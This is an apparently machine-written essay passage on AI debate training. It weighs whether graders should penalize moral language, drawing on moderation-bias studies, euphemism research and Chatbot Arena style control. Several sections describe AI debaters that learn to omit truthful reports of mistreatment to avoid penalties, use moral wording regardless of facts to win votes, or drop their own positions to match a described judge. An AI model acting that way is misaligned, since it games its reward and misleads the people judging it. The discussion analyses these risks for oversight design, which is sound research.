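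A grader that judges by tone could mark down a debater for repeating the nurse's true account and pass one who repeats the hospital's misleading account. The best evidence on both mistakes comes from outside AI debate. Researchers have tested how moderation software treats people's accounts of racism, and psychologists have tested how softened wording changes people's view of an act.

### Posts about racism on a neighbourhood platform

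Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, had access to millions of posts from a social media platform for neighbours. Lee compared posts by users who described being targets of racial discrimination in their neighbourhood with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Both algorithms and human users censored the posts about discrimination more often. Since both kinds of post were complaints, negativity alone doesn't explain the difference.

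In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lee and colleagues found that five widely used moderation algorithms, including the newest large language models of the time, disproportionately flagged the accounts of racism as toxic, as did the platform's users. In a follow-up experiment, merely witnessing this kind of suppression gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and of their place in it. Reframing the platform's guidelines reduced silencing by people across the political spectrum.

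Something other than moral language may explain these results, because people who describe racism often have to name racial groups or quote insults, and either could trigger the algorithms. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports an older test of Perspective, which Google launched in 2017 to score comments for toxicity. Perspective gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, compared with 3% when the speaker was "a French man". *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) also reports that five moderation services, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were more likely to suppress speech related to identity groups than other speech.

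This would be a worse fault in AI debate than overreacting to angry words. A debater can easily drop the word "abuse", but if staff had treated Mr Hale roughly because he was Black, no debater could report that reason without mentioning race.

The researchers couldn't confirm that every incident happened as the writer described it. The filters had no way to check accuracy either, so they would have flagged true accounts along with any false ones.

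### Do newer language models make the same mistake?

The models Lee and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Researchers have since found similar mistakes, but often in models of about the same age, so we know less about today's best models.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted as terms of pride or friendship. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each of the 300 posts. The systems' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

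About 59% of the posts used the slur in its reclaimed sense, so a program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompts. WildGuard, a moderation system, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its designers meant it to screen conversations with chatbots, so the test may have been unfair. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, and it gave many derogatory posts scores near zero.

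Adding definitions is the nearest equivalent to rewording a platform's guidelines, and it worked less reliably on models than the new guidelines did on people. Of the six systems that Chance and Chang could steer this way, four improved and two got worse. One of the four, Google's ShieldGemma, had been flagging too many reclaimed posts. After Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language was not a violation, its estimated probability of a violation fell on average by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It wrongly flagged fewer posts partly because it had become more lenient towards both kinds.

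The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Models repeated phrases from the definitions whether they called a post reclaimed or derogatory. A developer who defines warranted moral language for a grader should expect the same effect, and the grader may write that a charge "is supported by the facts", or that it isn't, without having compared the charge with the file.

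*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of both mistakes in ordinary text. Under a rule against severe or repeated strong language, at least one model flagged the saying "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day". At least one passed a message asking how to encourage a woman towards an extreme and possibly harmful bodily condition, perhaps because it contained no threatening words.

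Moderation systems also disagree. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that some flagged hate speech that others accepted. Two developers with the same written rule could therefore train quite different debaters if they used different systems to enforce it.

*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Thomas Davidson, who found that language models that handle images as well as text can judge hate speech in context much as people do. But a grader that matches people may still be unfair, because the human users in Lee's research also flagged too many accounts of racism.

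Slurs and hate speech aren't reports of mistreatment, so a developer should test a grader directly on reports of mistreatment. The developer could collect plain accounts of mistreatment and of equally upsetting accidents, all without moral words. If the grader flags the mistreatment more often, it is penalizing the subject rather than the wording.

### Calm words for harmful acts

Politeness is a poor sign that speech is harmless. Oh and Downey (2025), in *Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?*, criticize the toxicity model Perspective for its built-in assumption that civility is good for democracy. They distinguish incivility from intolerance, since a post can be rude while defending people's rights or courteous while attacking them. An undated project page, *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, describes a small test using 10 posts opposing hate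 that Perspective had wrongly flagged and 10 politely worded hateful posts that it had missed. The major toxicity models had improved somewhat but still had difficulty with these posts.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do harm without feeling that they have abandoned their moral standards. One way is euphemistic labelling, or giving a harmful act a sanitized name. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement* gives the example of calling innocent citizens "collateral damage". Bandura thought moral standards restrain people only when something activates them, and a bland name may fail to do that. He cited laboratory research in which people behaved much more aggressively when assault had a sanitized label.

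Bandura's theory is mainly about the people who do the harm. It would help explain how a decent nurse could hold down a crying man and record it as "staff assistance". A debate judge only reads about the act, so we also need to know whether euphemisms affect onlookers.

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, tested whether the term used for an action changes how people judge it. They ran four studies with 1,906 people in the United States. Participants read short statements that described someone's action with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. One version might say that Emily worked at a "meat processing plant" and another that she worked at a "slaughterhouse". People judged actions more favourably when they read the agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture".

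The participants also rated both kinds of description as largely truthful, and the speakers who used them as more moral and trustworthy than liars. This would make euphemism attractive to a debater who wants to win. An opponent could use the nurse's note to refute the claim "Nobody restrained Mr Hale", but the phrase "staff assistance" makes the morning sound harmless at much less risk.

In the last study, some participants also received factual details about the events, and the choice of term then had less influence, but still some. Walker acknowledged as a limitation that participants didn't know who was speaking or what that person stood to gain (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*). A debate judge knows that both sides are trying to win, and may be more suspicious.

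The effect extends to crimes. *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* describes experiments with 3,081 people, in which euphemistic labels for bribery and fraud made the offences seem less severe, which made people less motivated to punish them.

Someone who agrees with Bentham could use the same results to argue against harsh words. Walker and colleagues compared agreeable terms with disagreeable ones, so the difference in how people responded to "torture" and "enhanced interrogation" doesn't by itself show which term distorted their judgment. That depends on what the interrogators did. If they tortured a prisoner, "enhanced interrogation" misled anyone who approved because of the term, but if they only asked questions for a long time, "torture" was misleading.

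Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, also found that trust in a speaker depends on the audience's politics. Some people read that a politician wanted to "expand voting rights" or "reduce election security", and others read a neutral account of relaxing voter ID requirements and expanding mail-in voting. Democrats and Republicans trusted speakers who used their own side's terms more than speakers who used neutral terms, and they distrusted speakers who used the other side's terms. So a judge who already favours the vaccine trial may consider "staff assistance" a fair description and "held down" a biased one.

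### When restating is enough

Removing a post is harsher than penalizing a debater. In 2019 Facebook deleted a woman's post about racism as hate speech because it made a claim about white men as a group. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) adds that Facebook threatened to ban her for 72 hours if she tried to post it again. Someone describing their own mistreatment may reasonably resent having to use milder words, which is close to what Srinivasan calls affective injustice. An AI debater has no such experience of its own to report, and it can usually make its point another way.

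Restating works well in Mr Hale's case, and the judge loses very little. The debater against can say, "Two nurses held a resident's arm down while he cried." This leaves out the thick term "abuse" but gives the judge the grounds for it. The debater in favour can reply that nurses sometimes have to hold a confused patient's arm to do a blood test. The debater against can answer that such tests are usually for the patient's own good, while this one was for the trial.

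Restating an accusation in neutral terms works badly when the debater doesn't know the details. Suppose the nurse wrote only "What we did to Mr Hale was abuse" and then left her job. The debater can't describe what happened, and "A member of staff raised a concern" could equally refer to a minor complaint, such as a cold breakfast. The judge should hear that a witness who took part called it abuse, even if the opponent then points out that she gave no details. An exemption for quotations should therefore cover witnesses as well as residents and their families.

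A penalty on moral language can also silence truthful reports when the detector reacts to the event described instead of the wording. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 30% of plain accounts of mistreatment and 10% of other plain facts, and each flag lowers the debater's reward by 0.10. On average, mentioning mistreatment lowers the reward by 0.03 and mentioning another fact lowers it by 0.01. If mentioning either would raise the debater's share of the votes, and so its reward, by 0.02, the debater will learn to mention the other fact and leave out the mistreatment.

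A platform with the same filter would remove three in ten accounts of mistreatment, but the trained debater would eventually stop offering any account worth less than 0.03 in votes, including those the detector would have passed. Only the most persuasive accounts would reach the judge. The developer wouldn't see this in the penalty records, because the debater isn't penalized for accounts it doesn't offer.

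The developer should also hide the penalty from the judge until after the verdict. A judge who sees that a debater lost points for repeating the nurse's account may conclude that the account is false.

### What the opponent's reply can correct

*The truth about doublespeak*, from the University of Waterloo, quotes Walker as saying that people can often use this kind of manipulation without being corrected. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to correct it. If the debater in favour says "staff assistance", the debater against can quote the nurse's first sentence. Walker and colleagues' last study suggests that these details will weaken the euphemism's effect but not cancel it. An opponent might weaken it further by explaining that the phrase was chosen to hide the details.

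Replies can also discredit a true report. *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial* (Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues, 2024) found that people who watched such discussions disapproved of denial but also adopted it. A debater defending the hospital will often have to deny or play down the nurse's account. The judge may think less of that debater but still come to doubt the nurse. A judge who can read her note in the file is partly protected against this, unlike most people reading an online argument.

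A penalty on moralized wording could also weaken the correction of a euphemism. If one debater says "staff assistance," the obvious reply is "They call it assistance, but the nurse called it abuse." A detector would flag "abuse" but not the euphemism, so the debater who corrected the record would lose some of its reward while the one who misled the judge kept all of it.

### Would a fair rule also penalize euphemism?

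If developers penalize moral language because it can sway judges without informing them, they have the same reason to penalize euphemism. Walker and colleagues' results make it hard to defend a rule that penalizes moral words like "butchers" but not euphemisms like "staff assistance".

Euphemism, however, is harder to detect. "Assistance" accurately describes a nurse steadying a willing patient's arm, so a list of forbidden words would be useless. The grader has to compare the phrase with the file. Debaters with a length limit also can't mention everything, so a grader that penalized each omission would penalize every speech.

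A more workable rule would penalize wording that gives the judge a false belief about a fact that matters to the motion. To find such wording, the developer could ask test judges factual questions, as with "massacre". If people who read "staff assistance" tend to say that Mr Hale cooperated, or people who read "abuse" alone tend to say that someone struck him, the wording misled them. Testing every speech this way would be too slow, but the developer could train a grader on the results.

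During the debate, the opponent could challenge "staff assistance", just as it could challenge "usual procedures". In doing so, it should be able to quote the nurse without being penalized for the word "abuse".

Before using a grader, a developer could test it on four descriptions of that morning: the nurse's account; a false, furious account claiming that the staff beat Mr Hale; a full account in neutral wording; and the hospital's summary. A grader that judges by tone will penalize the nurse's account and the false one, and pass the other two. Making it more lenient would spare the nurse's account but might also let the false one through, and making it stricter wouldn't catch the hospital's summary. If the developer can't find a grader that penalizes only the false account and the summary, it would probably be safer not to penalize wording at all, because an opponent can answer an exaggerated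 charge, but a judge can't consider a true report that the debaters have learned to leave out.

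## Whether an AI debater's moral language is evidence

The nurse who wrote "It was abuse" had been in the room and was admitting her own part in it, so even a judge who never learned the details would have some reason to believe her. An AI debater that uses the word "abuse" was not in the room, and it earns a reward for winning. If its choice of words still gives the judge some evidence about what happened, a penalty removes that evidence.

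### What a person's outrage can tell a listener

People usually feel the outrage they express, and expressing it can be risky. Someone who accuses a colleague may lose a friend, provoke retaliation or look foolish if the charge is false. So when a person makes a serious accusation, a listener can infer that they probably believe it and probably have some grounds for believing it.

Psychologists who study outrage as a signal have mostly asked what it reveals about the person who expresses it. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied why people make sacrifices to punish selfishness that did them no harm. In their model, the personal loss from punishing is sometimes small and sometimes large. It is small more often for trustworthy people, partly because they have more allies to protect them from retaliation. The benefit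 of being chosen as a partner is greater than the small loss but less than the large one. Trustworthy people therefore punish more often, and onlookers can treat punishing as some evidence of trustworthiness.

Jordan and colleagues tested this with small sums of money. One player could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share, and a second player then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The second players sent 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to non-punishers, and the punishers gave back 8 points more. But when the first players could also help a stranger directly, fewer punished (30% instead of 41%). In that version, the second players sent punishers only 4 points more, and the punishers gave back no more than non-punishers.

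Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, studied outrage as well as punishment. In seven online experiments, 8,440 people rated their outrage at a player who kept 30 cents instead of sharing it with a stranger. Some also had a chance to share money themselves. Participants were anonymous, so they had no reputation to protect. Yet those who had no chance to share reported more outrage at the same act, 35.2 out of 100 compared with 30.2. Jordan and Rand argue that people react by habit as if others were watching, and that outrage is more useful as a sign of good character when a person has no better one to offer. On this account, even sincere outrage can vary with something other than how wrong the act was.

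The five-point difference is small, so people's outrage may still depend mostly on what happened. The larger problem for a judge is that these experiments are about trusting the speaker, and everyone in them already knew that the act was selfish. Outrage is evidence of a wrong only if the speaker has noticed something the listener hasn't, as the nurse had.

### When the developer assigns the side

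In their 2026 experiments on scientific and technical topics, Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a statement and told it to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric". They reminded it that winning was the main objective and forbade it to concede. A debater with these instructions would denounce the vaccine trial because the developer had assigned it that side. Similarly, hardly anyone treats a defence lawyer's indignation as evidence that the client is innocent, because the lawyer would have been just as indignant for a guilty one.

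People also discount outrage from someone with a personal stake. In *Why we don't always punish*, people choosing a partner for a trust game were much more willing to pick someone who had punished on another person's behalf than someone who had punished as the victim. An AI debater has a stake in the verdict, though it isn't a victim. It also faces few of the risks that a person does when making a false accusation, such as losing friends.

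A debater's moral language may still be some evidence of a real wrong. If the hospital's file showed that the residents had all volunteered in writing, an opponent could quote it to rebut the word "exploits." A debater that has access to the file and was trained against good opponents might therefore learn to use the word only where it holds up. Models also learn from human writing, in which people presumably say "exploits" more often about exploitation than about ordinary medical trials. The judge needs to know how much more often the debater uses such words when there is a real wrong than when there isn't. The judge doesn't have to ask whether the debater's anger is apt, because a debater could learn either pattern without feeling anything.

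### How much a judge can gain or lose from the wording

A model with invented numbers shows why it matters whether moral language is evidence. Suppose that half of the hospital trials debated involve a serious wrong, and that the judge knows nothing else about any particular trial. The debater against the trial uses moral language in 80% of the cases with a serious wrong and in 40% of those without one.

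Suppose that 50 of 100 debates involve a serious wrong, and that moral wording appears in 40 of those 50 and in 20 of the other 50. Of the 60 debates with moral wording, 40 involve a serious wrong, so a judge who sees such wording should raise the estimated probability of a serious wrong from 0.5 to 0.67. Of the 40 debates without it, 10 involve a serious wrong, so a judge who doesn't see it should lower the estimate to 0.25.

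We can grade judges with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's credence and the truth (1 if there was a serious wrong, 0 if there wasn't). Lower scores are better. A judge who never sees the wording stays at 0.5 in every case and scores 0.25.

Other judges may exaggerate the evidence. Moral wording should count as 2-to-1 evidence, which means that it doubles the odds of a serious wrong. A judge who treats it as 8-to-1 evidence reaches a credence of 0.89, and one who treats it as 30-to-1 reaches 0.97. In the table, every judge who sees the debater's wording drops to 0.25 when it contains no moral language.

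| How the judge reads moral wording | Score if debaters use it in 80% of real cases and 40% of others | Score if debaters use it 80% of the time either way |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees it | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| As 2-to-1 evidence | 0.208 | 0.285 |
| As 8-to-1 evidence | 0.238 | 0.383 |
| As 30-to-1 evidence | 0.263 | 0.438 |

In the first column of scores, even a judge who gives moral wording considerably too much weight does better than one who never sees it. A penalty that removed the wording would help only if the judge treated it as stronger than about 13-to-1 evidence. So showing that judges overreact to moral wording isn't enough to justify removing it.

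The second column shows what we might expect after training if moral wording wins votes and debaters learn to use it regardless of the facts. The wording then carries no information, and a judge who still reads it the way that used to be correct does worse than one who never sees it. A judge who noticed the change and ignored the wording would get back to 0.25. Measurements of the debaters' habits from before training would badly mislead a developer who relied on them afterwards.

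A penalty can also make the absence of moral words less informative. If every debater avoids them to avoid losing reward, their absence is no longer a good sign. A judge who didn't know about the penalty would still lower credence to 0.25 in every case and would score 0.313, worse than a judge who had learned nothing. The developer should therefore tell the judge that the rule exists, even if the judge doesn't find out which debater lost points until after the verdict.

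### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is that moral wording also conveys reasons. The model treats it only as a signal that appears more often when something is wrong. But a debater who says "exploits" is also making claims that the judge can check and the opponent can dispute. A judge who learns something from those claims could do far better than 0.208, so the model understates the harm a penalty might do.

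It also overstates the downside by assuming that the judge knows nothing else. If the debater chose its words entirely on the basis of the file, and the judge has read the same file carefully, the choice of words adds no evidence, and a judge who counted both would be counting the same evidence twice.

The model also treats all moral words the same and does not include the opponent. A Brier score can be calculated only when the correct answers are known, so a developer could use it only for factual questions, such as whether the residents had agreed to take part.

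### Can a penalty make moral words more informative?

In Jordan and colleagues' model, punishing is informative because trustworthy people gain more from it than they lose more often than others do. A developer could try to produce the same effect by deducting from the debater's reward when it uses moral language. Suppose "exploits" raises the debater's share of the votes by 0.12 when the file supports the charge, but by only 0.04 when it doesn't, because the opponent's reply wins most of those votes back. With a deduction of 0.08, the debater would benefit from using the word only when the file supports it, so the judge could rely on it much more.

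This is probably the best evidential argument for a deduction, and it supports a moderate one. A deduction above 0.12 would make the word disappear, and one below 0.04 would have no effect. The developer would have to estimate both gains by running debates with altered files, and keep re-estimating them, because as judges came to trust the word, an unsupported "exploits" would win more votes too, and eventually a deduction of 0.08 would no longer deter it. The method also fails if the opponent is too weak to expose a false charge, because the two gains would then be about the same.

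### Do models argue differently for what they believe?

If a debater argued differently when it believed its own side, a judge might be able to notice the difference. In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested whether belief affects how models debate moral dilemmas. They first asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to give clear answers to 300 questions, five times each. They counted a model's most common answer as its belief, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

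All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing the writers' beliefs, it preferred those that went against the writer's belief and rated them clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, but they doubt that the comparison fully applies to AI.

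Believers may have won simply because the judge already agreed with them. Many of the questions were lopsided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and models often believed the side that almost anyone would find easier to defend. The debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also seems to have had its own views, since it picked the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing.

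The study didn't count moral words, and its nearest measure was how much an argument attacked the other side, for example by disputing its premises or referring to "my opponent". Given one argument that matched the model's belief and one that didn't, GPT-5-chat picked the matching one as less attacking about 54% of the time. A judge who guessed that the model believed the milder argument would therefore do only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. In a real debate, the judge wouldn't have both of these arguments to compare.

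Even a perfect sign of belief would be of limited use, because the developer could find out what the model thinks about the vaccine trial more easily by asking it outside the debate. The model's answer might depend on who seems to be listening, however. When Carro and colleagues let models choose a side and described a judge who held the opposite view, the models frequently abandoned their own position. They rarely did so without a description of the judge.

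### AI debates invoke many values at once

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, studied something closer to moral wording. They had five AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, debate 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions at about the same length as the human debaters. A program then scored each argument for ten broad values, such as security, care for people close to us, and tradition.

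The human debates invoked 4.9 of the ten values on average, and the AI debates between 5.4 and 5.6. The clearest difference was within single speeches. Li and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each speech was spread across the values. Entropy is 0 when a speech concerns only one value and about 2.3 when it gives all ten equal weight. Human speeches averaged 1.25, roughly equivalent to dividing a speech equally among three and a half values. AI speeches averaged between 1.47 and 1.55, roughly equivalent to dividing it among four and a half.

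On the motion "Love is a necessity for humanity", the human speakers kept returning to dignity and care. One AI system also brought in pleasure, achievement, security and personal freedom. When 120 university debaters rated the debates without knowing who had produced them, they gave the human debates the highest marks for focus, but thought GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made their values slightly clearer than the human debaters did.

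This might suggest that AI debaters mention values whether or not much is at stake, but the study doesn't establish that, because Li and colleagues didn't compare serious cases with trivial ones. If a model does bring up security, freedom and care on nearly every topic, its mention of care for the residents gives the judge little information. Some of the values in the study, such as pleasure and achievement, also aren't especially moral. On motions about values, which most resemble moral questions, the results for whole debates were mixed: three of the AI systems spread their values slightly more thinly than people did, and two slightly less. Li and colleagues also warn against treating the values in a speech as evidence of what the model believes.

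The AI debaters also changed their mix of values less from speech to speech than the human debaters did. If a debater chose its moral words in response to the evidence, we would expect some change after an opponent produced a damaging fact. The smaller change may mean that AI debaters adapt less, but it could equally mean that they are more consistent.

Neither study shows that an AI debater's moral wording tracks how much is at stake. A developer could test this fairly easily by giving the debater against the trial many pairs of files that differ in one serious respect, such as whether the residents volunteered while they were well, and letting it choose its own words. The share of speeches with moral wording for each version of the files would replace the invented 80% and 40%. The developer should count again after each round of training, because training the debater to win votes can change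 when it uses moral wording.

### Showing the judge both versions

A developer who thinks the wording may contain some evidence could, for example, show the judge both a neutral and a charged version of each speech. The judge would read the neutral version first and write down a credence, then read the charged version and give a reason for any change in that credence.

Showing the judge both versions fixes the worst fault of neutral rewriting, because the judge can see what the neutral version leaves out. The comparison also draws attention to the loaded word, which may help. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges who noticed a rhetorical device didn't favour the side using it.

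But the judge still reads the charged words, and a judge who is swayed by them can usually invent a reason to justify it. The method also roughly doubles the reading, because both debaters would need two versions of every speech. Otherwise, the one with more text might benefit from its length. The method therefore seems better suited to a few important debates, or to checking a rewriting model, than to training on thousands of debates.

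### Flagging words for the opponent to challenge

A method that takes less work still lets the opponent challenge loaded words, but it doesn't deduct points when the debater fails to support them. A program marks words such as "exploits", and the extra evidence is whether the debater can support a marked word when challenged.

Suppose that in the model a challenged debater can produce good support in 90% of the cases with a serious wrong and in 20% of the others. A supported charge should then raise the judge's credence to 0.90, and an unsupported one should lower it to 0.20. The score of a judge who interprets all this correctly improves from 0.208 to 0.143. If debaters use moral wording 80% of the time whether or not there is a serious wrong, the score is still 0.151, compared with 0.25 for a judge who never sees the wording or the support. The score is almost as good when the wording carries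 no information because the judge relies on the support.

The closest evidence comes from people deciding whether to condemn someone. In *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, Jordan and Kteily (2023) invited Americans to sign real petitions, such as one calling for a professor to be fired over racist comments. Before deciding, participants could read articles arguing the other side. Observers thought well of people who signed, but better of signers who had spent longer on the opposing view. On a 100-point scale, Democrats rated the hasty signers 10 points lower than the careful ones, and Republicans rated them 5 points lower. More potential signers looked at the other side when they knew that observers would see whether they had.

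A judge who can see which challenges a debater has answered might create a similar incentive. But strongly partisan observers cared less about whether signers had considered the other side, and strong Republicans showed no clear preference, so a judge who already detests the vaccine trial might not mind an unanswered challenge. Finding support for a charge is harder than reading an article, and a capable debater may produce support that sounds good but is weak. That would bring the 90% and 20% closer together, and the judge would learn less.

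### Style control

The third alternative leaves the debate alone and corrects the votes afterwards. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, shows people two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction for answers that win because they are long or attractively formatted. A simplified version of their equation is

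log-odds that A beats B = *β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub> + *γz*

The two *β*s are the models' scores. *z* measures a difference in style, such as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length, and *γ* is how much that difference affects votes. A computer estimates all of them together from many votes, and the ranking uses only the *β*s. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered far more than headings, bold type or lists.

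In 2025 Arena, the organization that runs the rankings, extended the method to emotional tone, using another AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, possibly because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. These are preferences in casual conversation, so they are a poor guide to how a judge would react to "exploits".

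In AI debate, *z* could be the difference in the number of moral words. Suppose the judge gives the debater arguing against the trial a 55% chance of being right, that debater has used four more moral words than its opponent, and past debates suggest that each extra word adds 0.05 to the log-odds. Removing the effect of the words lowers the 55% to 50%. A debater trained on corrected verdicts would, on average, neither gain nor lose by using moral words. Style control is in effect a penalty on moral words, with its size estimated from data instead of guessed by the developer. If moral words don't sway judges, the penalty is about zero.

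However, the estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that using moral words is uncorrelated with being right. Suppose half the cases are real, and a judge who ignores wording finds the truth 70% of the time from the file alone. If debaters use moral wording in 80% of real cases and 40% of others, the debater against the trial will win 57% of the debates where it uses moral wording and 40% of the rest. Style control would attribute most or all of that gap to the wording, even though the judge ignored it, and would penalize the debater for using moral words in the right cases.

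Chatbot Arena's researchers acknowledge a similar problem with length, since a longer answer may also be a better one, and hope to run randomized trials. A developer of AI debate could run one now by preparing a charged and a neutral version of the same speech and choosing at random which one the judge sees. That would remove the false effect in the example, but *γ* would still be an average. If "exploits" wins votes in some debates by pointing out something true and in others by its sound alone, style control subtracts the same amount in both cases. An opponent who challenges the word can help the judge tell them apart.
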